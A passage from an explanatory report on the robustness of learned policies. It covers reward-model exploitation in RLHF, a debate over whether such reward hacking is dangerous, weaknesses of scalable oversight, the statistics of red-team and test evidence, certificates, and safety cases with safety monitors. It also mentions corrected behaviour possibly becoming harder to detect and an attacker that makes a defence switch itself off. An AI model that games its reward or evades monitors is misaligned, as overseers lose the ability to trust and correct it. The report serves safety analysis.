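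This resembles the learned attacks on policies, except that the victim is the reward model and nobody set out to attack it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, rates the risk of exploitation as high for RLHF and low to medium for imitation learning, in which a model is trained to copy examples and is not rewarded for fooling a reward model. These ratings are FAR.AI's judgement rather than measurements.

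*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that the "adversary" may be just the training algorithm, which can find such inputs without any intelligence by adjusting weights in whatever direction raises the reward.

Training a model against a reward model can produce bad answers even when the reward model's average error is low. Suppose a model can give 1,000 answers to a question. The reward model correctly gives 999 of them a score of 1. The other is nonsense and deserves 0, but the reward model gives it 2. The average error is only 0.002, but a model trained purely for the highest score will end up giving the nonsense answer every time.

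Developers usually limit this by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. It then maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, π₀ is the original model and π is the model in training. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the answers have changed, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

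If the original model is equally likely to give any of the 1,000 answers, then after training with β = 1 it gives the nonsense answer about 0.3% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so 96% of the time. A strong penalty protects against the reward model's errors, but it also limits how much the model can learn from correct rewards.

Scores that people write by hand can have similar gaps. Benaharon and colleagues scored their humanoid partly on its highest walking speed. As a precaution, robots that didn't finish got credit only for distance, so that a fast fall couldn't beat a completed walk. They don't report that any agent had exploited the score. Shi's first adversary came closer to exploiting one, because it earned its reversed reward by making the robot walk badly, without ever causing the fall the researchers wanted.

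### A danger, or only a cost?

Adam Gleave, who worked on the attack on KataGo, debated the seriousness of this problem online with a sceptic named Ryan. Ryan argued that RLHF corrects itself. When the model starts exploiting an error in the reward model, people see the bad answers and rate them low, the reward model is updated on those ratings, and training continues. The reward model therefore only has to be roughly right about the answers that the current model gives, rather than right about every possible answer.

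On this view, a fragile reward model just means that developers need more human feedback. Ryan added that larger models seem to need less feedback, that RLHF works well enough to be commercially popular, and that companies have a strong incentive to fix such failures because those failures make products worse. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on people's preferences without a separate reward model to exploit.

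Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary RLHF. If people keep supplying ratings, the worst result is a model that moves from one exploit to the next, which he called "useless, but probably not that dangerous". He disagreed about how much feedback it would take. Suppose answers differ in 20 ways, each with two possibilities. If the reward model learned a general lesson about each, 20 lessons might be enough. If people had to correct every combination separately, they would need 2²⁰ corrections, or about a million.

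Training on known attacks has made networks harder to fool but not robust, and Gleave saw no reason why the accidental adversarial training in RLHF should work better. In Go, nine rounds of attack and defence produced a program that beat the attackers it had trained against but still lost to new ones.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to Ryan. Attackers in Go could train against a frozen program for as long as they needed, while a developer can update the reward model before the other model finds many weaknesses. The Go defenders also learned to resist each particular attack with little computing, and Ryan's argument requires only such repairs to specific weaknesses, as long as they come quickly enough.

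Gleave also worried that some damage might outlast the correction. If training rewards bad behaviour for a while, part of the model may learn to pursue it. Later corrections might remove that part, or might train it to be harder to detect. Ryan doubted that briefly exploiting a reward model would have much effect on how the model behaves elsewhere, and Gleave said his view didn't depend on such an effect.

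He also suggested a way to avoid the problem. Developers could train the model for a while, collect people's ratings of its answers, and use them to update the reward model. They would then return the main model to its earlier state and repeat the training with the better reward model, so the final model would never have been rewarded for the exploits that people caught. This would take much more feedback than usual, and the extra amount would roughly measure how much extra work the fragility creates.

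### When people cannot judge the answers

Ryan's argument depends on somebody noticing a bad answer. If a model writes a proof or a program too complicated for its raters to check, they may rate a convincing mistake highly, and the mistake goes uncorrected. Gleave thought this was perhaps their most interesting disagreement.

Proposals for such cases, known as scalable oversight, use AI systems to help people judge. In debate, for example, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Ryan thought his argument would carry over to these methods, and that exploits would again make extra feedback necessary. But an AI system that checks what people can't is itself a network with exploitable errors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the risk for these methods as high, as it does for RLHF.

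Gleave described one way Ryan could still be right. People often can't judge an answer, so any such method has to cope with a judge who says "I don't know". If the helper could learn to say the same whenever an input looked designed to fool it, the method could handle those inputs like other hard cases. Recognising such inputs is difficult, but Gleave thought it was probably easier than judging them all correctly.

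The answer to the dispute therefore depends on whether people can judge the output. While they can, the evidence favours Ryan's view that a fragile reward model mostly wastes time and money. Once they can't, more feedback from the same people won't help, because their ratings contain the same mistakes. Developers would need some other check, such as running a program to see whether it works, and training would reward the model for finding the gaps in that check too.

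## What can attacks, passed tests and proved bounds establish?

A result is evidence about a policy only if it is likelier for one kind of policy than for another. Suppose a policy is either acceptable for some use or too risky for it. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the result is in each case:

Λ = P(result | too risky) / P(result | acceptable).

Multiplying the earlier odds by Λ (lambda) gives the new odds. If a tester starts at even odds that a policy is too risky, a result with Λ = 9 raises the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A result with Λ = 1/9 lowers the probability to 10%, and one with Λ = 1 leaves it at 50%. The absolute value of log₂ Λ gives the strength of the evidence in bits, and each bit doubles or halves the odds.

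### When a successful attack is no news

Suppose an attack breaks 90% of the policies that are too risky and 90% of the acceptable ones. Then Λ = 0.9/0.9 = 1, so a successful attack doesn't help the tester tell which kind of policy they have. Kaur (2026) makes this point about attacks on language models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and concludes that an attack's success rate is the wrong measure of its value as evidence.

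The table gives the likelihood ratios for four invented attacks.

| Risky policies it breaks | Acceptable policies it breaks | Λ if it succeeds | Λ if it fails |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 0.91 |

The attack in the bottom row is weak, so its failure is little evidence that a policy is reliable. But it hardly ever breaks an acceptable policy, so a successful attack would suggest that the policy is unacceptable.

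A successful attack can still refute a universal claim. If a developer claims that no change within ε makes a policy fail, a single change within ε that makes it fail disproves the claim, even if the same attack would break many other policies.

Λ depends on the intended use. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that input changes of at most 1/255 ruined the performance of ordinary DQN agents in all four Atari games tested. If nobody can alter the inputs once the agent is in use, the same attack on another DQN agent would probably succeed whether or not that agent does its job well, so Λ is close to 1. If somebody can alter them, a policy that collapses this way is too risky for that reason alone, and Λ is very large.

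### The rule of three

A clean test record limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. If a policy fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore put the failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This means that a policy with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such test series, not that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%.

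Kaur traces the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they have not yet seen it.

### A controller that must almost never fail

Suppose a controller must fail less than once in ten million hours. By the rule of three, a tester needs 30 million hours without a failure to show this. That is about 3,400 years for one robot, or 3.4 years for a thousand robots running day and night. If one of them fails once, the tester needs about 47 million hours in total.

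Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone attacked a neural network policy. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Running ten copies until the first failure would take 114,155 years on average, and running 10,000 would still take 114 years.

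Such strict requirements can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) cites a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for civil aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one in 30 years.

Ten thousand simulated robots running at 100 times normal speed would cover 30 million hours of operation in 30 hours. But this bounds the failure rate only in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out worn motors, more simulated hours won't reveal how the policy copes with them.

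A tester might hope to make up the shortfall with prior knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini show how much that would take. An observer who starts with no information and sees t₀ hours without a failure should give the system a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of lasting another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 but only a 0.01% chance of lasting ten million. With prior knowledge, the probability becomes

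[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ,

where the observer starts out roughly as if they had already seen a failures in b hours. Take a = 1, and suppose the observer wants an even chance of a million further hours after a 1,000-hour test. Then b must be 999,000, so nearly all the confidence has to come from before the test.

The training method's record can't easily justify that confidence. If a method has produced a good enough policy on all eight earlier projects, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. That estimate also assumes that the projects are similar, and RADIAL's success on one simulated robot didn't carry over to others.

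Redundancy has a similar weakness. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that vote once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per vote. If their errors are independent, the chance that two err on the same vote is about one in 100 million per hour. If they aren't, the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%, and showing that joint errors are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system fails rarely enough. Neural networks are unlikely to err independently, since separately trained Atari policies fail on some of the same altered images, and separately trained Go programs misjudge the same rings of stones.

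Littlewood and Strigini point out that fixing a fault can introduce a new one of any severity, so the tester needs a long run without failures after the fix to regain confidence. Retraining a policy can change weights throughout the network, which makes it hard to argue that tests of the old version still apply.

### How much evidence is in a clean record?

Kaur compares a failure rate that is too high with one half as large. If n trials produce no failures,

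Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ,

where p is the higher rate. The table gives the evidence in bits from 520 trials, the size of a common set of harmful prompts for language models. The arithmetic is the same for independent runs of a robot.

| Higher failure rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 3.779 towards acceptable | 2.772 towards acceptable |
| 1 in 200 | 1.882 towards acceptable | 0.879 towards acceptable |
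| 1 in 1,000 | 0.375 towards acceptable | 0.625 towards too risky |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.038 towards acceptable | 0.963 towards too risky |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 towards acceptable | 0.996 towards too risky |

At 1 in 100, a clean record multiplies the odds in favour of the lower failure rate by about 14. A single failure also favours the lower rate, because we would expect about five at the higher rate. At 1 in 100,000, a clean record changes the odds by only about a quarter of one percent, since both policies would almost certainly pass. Comparing the risky policy with one that never fails would roughly double the evidence from a clean record, but for such rare failures that is still almost nothing.

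The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. If using an unsafe policy is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the policy is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, Kaur calculates that the evidence must shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 trials without a failure when the failure rate at issue is 1 in 100, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000.

These figures assume that the trials are independent. If testers run 25 trials on each of several similar tracks, and results on the same track have a correlation of 0.1, the 520 trials provide only about as much information as 153 independent ones. The trials must also resemble actual use, because passing every trial in one set of conditions gives no upper bound on the failure rate in another unless the tester has some reason to link the two.

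Treating the upper limit as the best estimate can also lead to bad decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such caution may backfire in later calculations. Suppose an old controller fails in 1% of runs, and a new one has passed 100 runs without a failure. The upper limit for the new one is 3%, so an operator who used that as its failure rate would keep the old controller, even though the new one may well be safer.

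### Why a failed attack can outweigh thousands of tests

A good attack usually finds one of the rare failures that a random test of a risky policy usually misses, so the attack is much more likely to fail if the policy is acceptable. Suppose an attack campaign would break 90% of risky policies and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, Λ = 0.1/0.9, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the policy is acceptable. Kaur calculates that getting as much evidence from passive tests would take about 4,400 clean trials, if a risky policy fails in 1 of every 1,000 trials on average and an acceptable one fails half as often.

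*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, the 2018 paper on rare catastrophic failures, measured this advantage on policies that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing. It trained a network to predict, from the starting conditions, whether a run would end in failure. The final policies failed too rarely to provide many examples, so the network learned from earlier versions, which had failed more often during training. The tester then drew many ordinary starting conditions and ran the policy on the one with the highest predicted risk.

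The typical humanoid policy fell once in 110,000 random runs, but the search found a fall after 33 runs on average. For driving, random testing found one failure in 1,000 runs, and the search found one after 5 on average. If the search works as well on a new humanoid policy with the same failure rate, it would find no falls in 100 runs only about 5% of the time. By the rule of three, random testing would need 330,000 runs without a fall to give the same assurance.

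This kind of search can also yield a failure rate. Suppose icy bends appear in 1% of ordinary drives but in half of test runs. A crash on an icy bend then counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02 of a crash. If 1,000 test runs produce ten crashes, all on icy bends, the estimated rate in ordinary driving is 10 × 0.02/1,000, or 1 in 5,000. This method, called importance sampling, took 15,000 runs to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, while random testing took 510,000.

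To estimate a failure rate from a search for failures, the tester has to know how often each situation occurs in ordinary use, and the search must have some chance of choosing every situation in which the policy can fail. Nobody knows how often a pixel pattern calculated by an optimiser would occur in ordinary use, so the attack's success can't be turned into a failure rate.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a policy is safe if the attack would probably have failed against a risky policy too. Carlini and colleagues give the example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the harmful inputs. A standard gradient attack then fails, but one that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs may succeed. They therefore consider tests with non-adaptive attacks, which are not tailored to the defence, of very limited use.

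Testers can check an attack's strength by running it on a policy they already know is too risky. Kaur calls this a positive control and finds that laboratories almost never report the result. Andam and colleagues found that the best attack settings differ from one defence to another, so the control has to resemble the real target. An attack that reliably breaks undefended policies may be weak against a defended one, as the original ring attack was against later versions of KataGo. Testers also have to estimate how often the attack breaks acceptable policies, which is even harder.

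If an expert makes 100 attempts and bases each on the one before, the whole campaign counts as one trial. Treating the attempts as 100 independent trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. For a second trial, testers need to start again, preferably with a different person or a new random seed.

Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful attacker can't make a system fail, this is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't either. But that holds only for randomness the attacker could have imitated. For example, the digit classifier that resisted small attacks did worse than an ordinary one in heavy noise, which exceeded the attacker's limit.

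### Guaranteeing an action with interval bounds

A certificate replaces the search for a harmful input with a calculation that covers every permitted input. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, lets each input vary by up to ε and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each part of the network can take. If the lowest value of the chosen action is above the highest value of every other action, no permitted change to the input can alter the choice.

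Take a tiny network with inputs x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2 and two internal units, h₁ and h₂.

| Quantity | No change | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Value of "up" = h₁ + h₂ | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| Value of "down" = h₂ | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

At ε = 0.05, "up" is worth at least 1.0 and "down" at most 0.9, so the network will always choose "up". At ε = 0.1, the ranges overlap, so the method can't certify the action. But no attack would work there either, because "up" exceeds "down" by exactly h₁, which is at least 0.2. The method can't show this because it allows h₂ to be low for "up" and high for "down" at the same time. A missing certificate therefore doesn't prove that a harmful input exists.

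If the method certifies every action in a run, an attacker who stays within ε can't change the run, so the return is guaranteed too. This lets ordinary tests cover attacked runs. If 1,000 independent runs all succeed and every action in them has a certificate, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.3% even with such an attacker.

Oikarinen and colleagues used interval bounds to train the RADIAL policies, penalising overlap between the ranges of actions with different values. The table gives their results at ε = 1/255 for Q-value agents trained with RADIAL and with the SA penalty from Zhang and colleagues.

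| Game | Training | Actions certified | Score under PGD | Worst-case estimate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BankHeist | SA | 97.6% | 1,237 | 1,197 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL | 98.1% | 1,350 | 1,345 |
| Pong | SA | 100% | 21 | 21 |
| Pong | RADIAL | 89.4% | 21 | 21 |
| RoadRunner | SA | 60.2% | 44,300 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL | 99.4% | 44,445 | 45,770 |

To estimate the worst case, the testers make the agent take, at each step, the action it values least among those the bounds can't rule out. This doesn't prove a lower limit, because the action the agent values least isn't always the most damaging. In a small check on Freeway, the estimate was too optimistic in 3 of 40 episodes at some settings. Trying every possible sequence of actions would give a true lower limit when the game and the policy involve no chance, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game.

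In RoadRunner, the SA agent did well under attack, but its worst-case estimate was 0. Similarly, an ordinary Pong agent trained with A3C scored 21 points under attack but had a worst-case estimate of −21. These two results don't show whether the attack was too weak to find the harmful inputs or the bounds were too loose to show that there were none.

The share of certified actions also does not reliably predict the return. The RADIAL agent in Pong lacked a certificate for about one action in ten, yet its estimated worst-case return was still perfect, presumably because those actions had little effect on the score. But if 1% of actions lack a certificate in a run of 1,000 steps, an attacker may have ten chances to interfere, and one could be enough to make a walking robot fall.

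### Guaranteeing a return with random noise

Randomised smoothing protects a policy by adding Gaussian noise to each of its observations. If an attacker shifts an observation slightly, the distributions of the noisy original and the noisy shifted observation still overlap heavily, so the policy receives much the same inputs. This holds for any policy network.

Li and colleagues, in their 2026 work on certificates, use an exact limit on the difference. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's shift is at most ε, the probability of any outcome changes by at most

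2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1,

where Φ is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100, and a policy averages 80 with noise of σ = 0.2. A shift of ε = 0.05 can change the probability of any outcome by at most 2Φ(0.125) − 1, or about 10%. In the worst case, that much probability moves from returns of 100 to returns of 0, so the average is still at least 70. With ε = 0.2 the guarantee falls to about 42, and with ε = 0.5 to about 1. More noise gives a stronger guarantee for the same average, but it also makes the task harder.

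Testers estimate the average of 80 from a limited number of runs. With 10,000 runs, a standard allowance for sampling error takes off another 1.6 points at 99% confidence, leaving a final bound of about 68. The guarantee is therefore partly statistical and, like any test result, depends on the conditions of the runs.

The budget ε here covers the whole episode, whereas the attacks on walking robots had a fresh budget at every step. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker changes only the first observation. For an earlier method, policy smoothing, a similar simplification was backed by a proof that the worst case can be reduced to one where the attacker uses the whole budget at the start. If an attacker shifted each of 1,000 observations by a straight-line distance of 0.05, the total would be 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.6. With σ = 0.2, the formula would then let nearly all of the probability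 move, making the guarantee useless.

An average can hide rare disasters, so Li and colleagues certify a risk-sensitive score instead:

(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)],

where R is the return and β is a negative number that penalises variation. With β = −0.2, a policy that always earns 5 scores 5, while one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability scores about 2.8.

They calculated certified lower bounds for Lunar Lander, for balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), and for deciding when to repair a machine. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher bounds than ordinary ones, even when the bound was on the plain average. In Lunar Lander, the bounds rose as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The repair task suggests a reason, because a cautious policy there repairs the machine early, so a small error in the reading is less likely to change its decision, but an extremely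 cautious one pays for needless repairs.

The bounds are strong only for small budgets. In Lunar Lander, Li and colleagues used noise of 0.05 and considered budgets up to 1. By the formula above, a budget of 0.1 allows 68% of the probability to move, and a budget of 0.2 allows 95%. In CartPole, where they used noise of 0.2, a budget of 0.1 allows only 20%.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate does not cover changes larger than its bound. The SA agent in Pong had a certificate for every action at 1/255 and won 21–0 under attack. When the attack was increased to 5/255, which is still only five brightness steps, its average score was −19.75.

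A certificate covers only the kind of change it is defined for. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address changes in the environment, and warn that words like "certified" and "robustness" may sound more convincing to non-experts than they should. A certificate for pixel changes of 1/255 doesn't cover a tilted camera, which can alter many pixels by much more, or a slippery floor, which may not alter the picture at all.

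A guarantee that the action will stay the same also doesn't show that the action is right. A policy that ignores its observations would get a perfect certificate for any ε, as the PPO driver on Highway probably would. If KataGo overlooks a threatened ring of stones, a proof that it would play the same move after a tiny change to its input shows only that it would make the same mistake.

Finally, the calculation depends on a description of the system that may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to make errors in proofs much rarer, but they expected mismatches between a proof's assumptions and the real world to remain. For example, a proof that ANYmal keeps its balance with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees would not cover rough or slippery ground, where the errors can be larger.

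## How should a safety case use this evidence?

Attack results, test records and certificates each describe one policy under stated conditions. A safety case sets out the reasoning from this evidence to a decision about whether to deploy the policy. When a tester reports a new attack, readers of a good safety case can find the step it affects and see what else depends on that step.

### The parts of a safety case

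A safety case for a robot that carries boxes around a warehouse might claim that the robot will injure fewer than one person in ten years. The evidence might be 100,000 simulated trips in which it hit nobody. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the simulator reproduces the robot's brakes and the way people walk. The operating conditions limit the claim, for example to dry indoor floors and speeds below one metre per second.

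A defeater is a reason a step in the argument may fail. For example, if rain blows in through the loading door, the floor isn't always dry, and the simulated trips are a poor guide to how the robot brakes there. The team can gather new evidence, change the robot, narrow the claim, or record the doubt and accept it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that people outside the company also look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

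An attack is one way to search for defeaters, but whether a successful attack is a defeater depends on the claim. For example, a harmful pixel change doesn't affect the claim that a policy crashes in fewer than 1% of runs when its camera works properly.

### AMLAS and its adaptation to reinforcement learning

The best-known method for building such a case around a neural network is AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, which they wrote mainly for networks that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation for agents that learn by acting. Both methods have six stages, and a team that finds a problem at one stage may have to go back to an earlier one.

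| Stage | What AMLAS requires | What changes in AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the system and its surroundings, and decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet | Nothing |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | The requirements cover sequences of actions, so they overlap with those for the whole system |
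| 3. Data | Set standards for the data, then collect separate sets for training, internal testing and verification | Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three datasets |
| 4. Learning | Train the model, test it and record the design choices | The record includes the reward function |
| 5. Verification | Have an independent team test the model or prove properties of it | The team follows the verification plan, which the developers have not seen |
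| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test the whole system and monitor it in use | The log of failures covers the sequence of states that led to each one |

Three of these stages use robustness evidence. In stage 2, the team specifies the conditions the model must handle, such as a defined range of lighting. In stage 5, the verification team checks that the model handles them. In stage 6, the team has to show that the whole system stays safe when the model receives wrong inputs, whether from a noisy sensor or an attacker.

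Hawkins and colleagues want these requirements to be meaningful to the system's users. They point out that users can't infer much about how the system will perform in rain from knowing that no pixel change below 0.06 alters its answer for one image. Knowing how much blur it can tolerate is more useful, because dirt on a lens causes blur.

Stage 3 changes the most because a reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data. Engineers who train an image classifier can check in advance whether the dataset includes pictures taken at night, but an agent's data depends on its behavior, which changes as it learns. As a vehicle gets better at avoiding an obstacle, it gets close to it less often, so it has little practice at escaping from close range. KataGo had a similar gap because it rarely built the rings of stones it needed to learn about.

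Imrie and colleagues therefore apply the standards for data to the simulator, which must match the real machine and cover the situations the machine will encounter. Engineers also need to check which of those situations the agent reached in the simulator, because even a good simulator isn't enough if the agent never reaches the dangerous ones. The reward function also influences which situations the agent reaches, but engineers don't design it until stage 4. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap to future work.

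### The delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. The vehicle has to reach a destination while avoiding one obstacle and spending little time in eight "unsafe zones", which might damage its load. It has 48 range readings, 16 each for the destination, the zones and the obstacle. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep.

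The policy earns reward for getting closer to the destination. It loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle. The developers tested it in 1,000 trials with objects in random places. The verification team then ran 500 more random trials and 250 trials in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

| Requirement | Developers' tests | Random verification | Starts near the obstacle |
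|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reach the destination in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend at most 20 steps in unsafe zones (average shown) | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements in general but fails the first two near the obstacle, and they advise going back to stage 3. The developers' random trials had not revealed this problem.

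Even without an attack, the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. With 500 trials, a measured success rate of 60.8% could easily be off by four percentage points, so it doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 60%. An average of 15.5 steps in the zones also doesn't show that the vehicle keeps to the 20-step limit, because the average would be the same if it spent no steps there on half its missions and 31 on the other half.

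The verification team also used model checking, which calculates probabilities from a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. The results were similar, but they aren't a proof about the network because the model's probabilities came from 5,000 trials. The paper also mixes up the codes for reaching the destination and hitting the obstacle in its formulas, which, taken literally, require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results clearly follow the intended meaning, but the error shows why Hawkins and colleagues ask teams to justify every translation of a safety requirement into a formula.

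### Writing the case, then breaking it

In the safety case, the top claim about collisions could be that the vehicle collides in at most 10% of missions in this building. Three sub-claims would support it. The evidence for sub-claim A comes from the paper, and the rest is invented for the example.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A. With accurate range readings, the policy collides in at most 10% of missions | 27 collisions in 500 random trials, and 19 in 250 trials that began near the obstacle |
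| B. No error of up to 5 centimetres in the readings causes a collision | An attack on the policy that found no such error |
| C. The real vehicle and building match the simulator, and the readings are never off by more than 5 centimetres | Measurements of the sensors, wheels and floor, and supervised runs in the building |

Now suppose another tester finds that the simulated vehicle steers into the obstacle when two of the obstacle readings are 3 centimetres too long for one second.

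One counterexample makes sub-claim B false, because B rules out every such error. The discovery does not affect A, whose trials used accurate readings, or C, because it is not evidence of how well the simulator matches the building.

The top claim has lost its support, but it could still be true, because it allows some collisions. The team could try weakening B to account for how often harmful errors occur. If they occur in 1% of missions and always cause a collision, the collision rate rises from 5.4% to at most 6.4%, which is still acceptable. To support the 1% figure, the team would have to measure real sensor errors over many missions, including how long the errors last. If an intruder can alter the readings at will, the 1% figure no longer applies, and the top claim may well be false.

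### Three repairs

The team could retrain the policy with the harmful error included. The old trials tested a different policy, so the team would have to repeat them to support A. For B, the tester would have to develop a new attack against the new weights, with at least as much effort as before.

If the policy now withstands the old attack, that is weak evidence of reliability, because it shows only that the policy handles that one error. A Go program still lost to a new attacker after nine rounds of training against attackers. The old attack has also become part of the training material. Hawkins and colleagues keep verification data away from developers because developers who see it may fix those particular cases without solving the general problem. The old attack is still worth rerunning, since a failure would show that the policy still has the known error.

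A second option is to keep the policy and narrow the operating conditions, for example by requiring sensors accurate to 1 centimetre. Old trials that fall within the new conditions still count. The old attack used a 3-centimetre error, which is now outside the limit, so the tester has to search again for harmful errors of up to 1 centimetre.

The team also needs evidence that the vehicle will stay within the new limits. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that is approved only for daylight and hands control back to its driver when the light fades. Light is easy to measure, but a vehicle can't detect a 2-centimetre error in a reading if it has nothing to compare the reading with. The four-legged robot ANYmal had the same difficulty with errors in its orientation. To deal with such errors, the team would probably need a second set of sensors or frequent calibration.

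The third repair is a monitor that can overrule the policy. Imrie and colleagues suggest something similar, which they call post-shielding: the system replaces a dangerous action with a preset one that engineers know to be safe. Suppose a separate sensor, wired directly to the brakes, stops the vehicle when anything is too close. The stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. At 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 metres. Allowing 0.05 metres for the monitor's own error, it must brake at 0.40 metres.

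That monitor would prevent the vehicle from moving off if it started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. If the team halves the top speed, the braking threshold falls to about 0.16 metres, and the vehicle can set off. The policy would then have to finish its missions at the lower speed, so the team would need to retest its energy use.

With a monitor, the team can replace B with the claim that the vehicle stops before it hits anything, whatever the policy does. The evidence would include braking tests with the heaviest load on the slipperiest floor, and tests on low, thin and shiny objects that the sensor might miss. The monitor must not rely on the policy's obstacle readings, or the same error could affect both. Hawkins and colleagues also ask for evidence that the system's response is acceptable. Stopping prevents a collision, but a vehicle that stops inside an unsafe zone may exceed its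 20-step limit there, and an aircraft can't just stop.

Rerunning the old attack would test the monitor in only one situation. A new attacker should target the vehicle and monitor together, perhaps by steering towards something the monitor can't detect. In the driving simulations by Benaharon and colleagues, an attacker learned to make a defence switch itself off.

The monitor seems the most convincing repair for this vehicle. It is simple enough for engineers to analyse, and most of the evidence for the monitor would still hold if the policy were retrained. Hawkins and colleagues allow a team to demand less of a learned component when a conventional one backs it up.

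### What regulators ask for

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for self-driving vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver. They must also have their safety management audited and monitor the vehicles in use.

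These rules make the safety case central. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must submit claims, arguments and evidence, and that regulators check whether the test scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that rely more on this approach than on strict pass/fail tests. Once a tester has found a strange sensor error, it becomes much harder for a manufacturer to argue that the error was not reasonably foreseeable.

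The rules exist as a binding regulation for countries that apply it and as a template that countries such as the United States and China may turn into national law. The binding regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

Regulators have not settled how to treat retraining. UN guidance from 2024, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), recommends renewed certification for AI software updates that significantly change certified functions. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 to audit how a company manages its AI, so that each model update would not need fresh approval. Retraining can replace old weaknesses with new ones, so such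 an audit would need to check that the company attacks each new version afresh.

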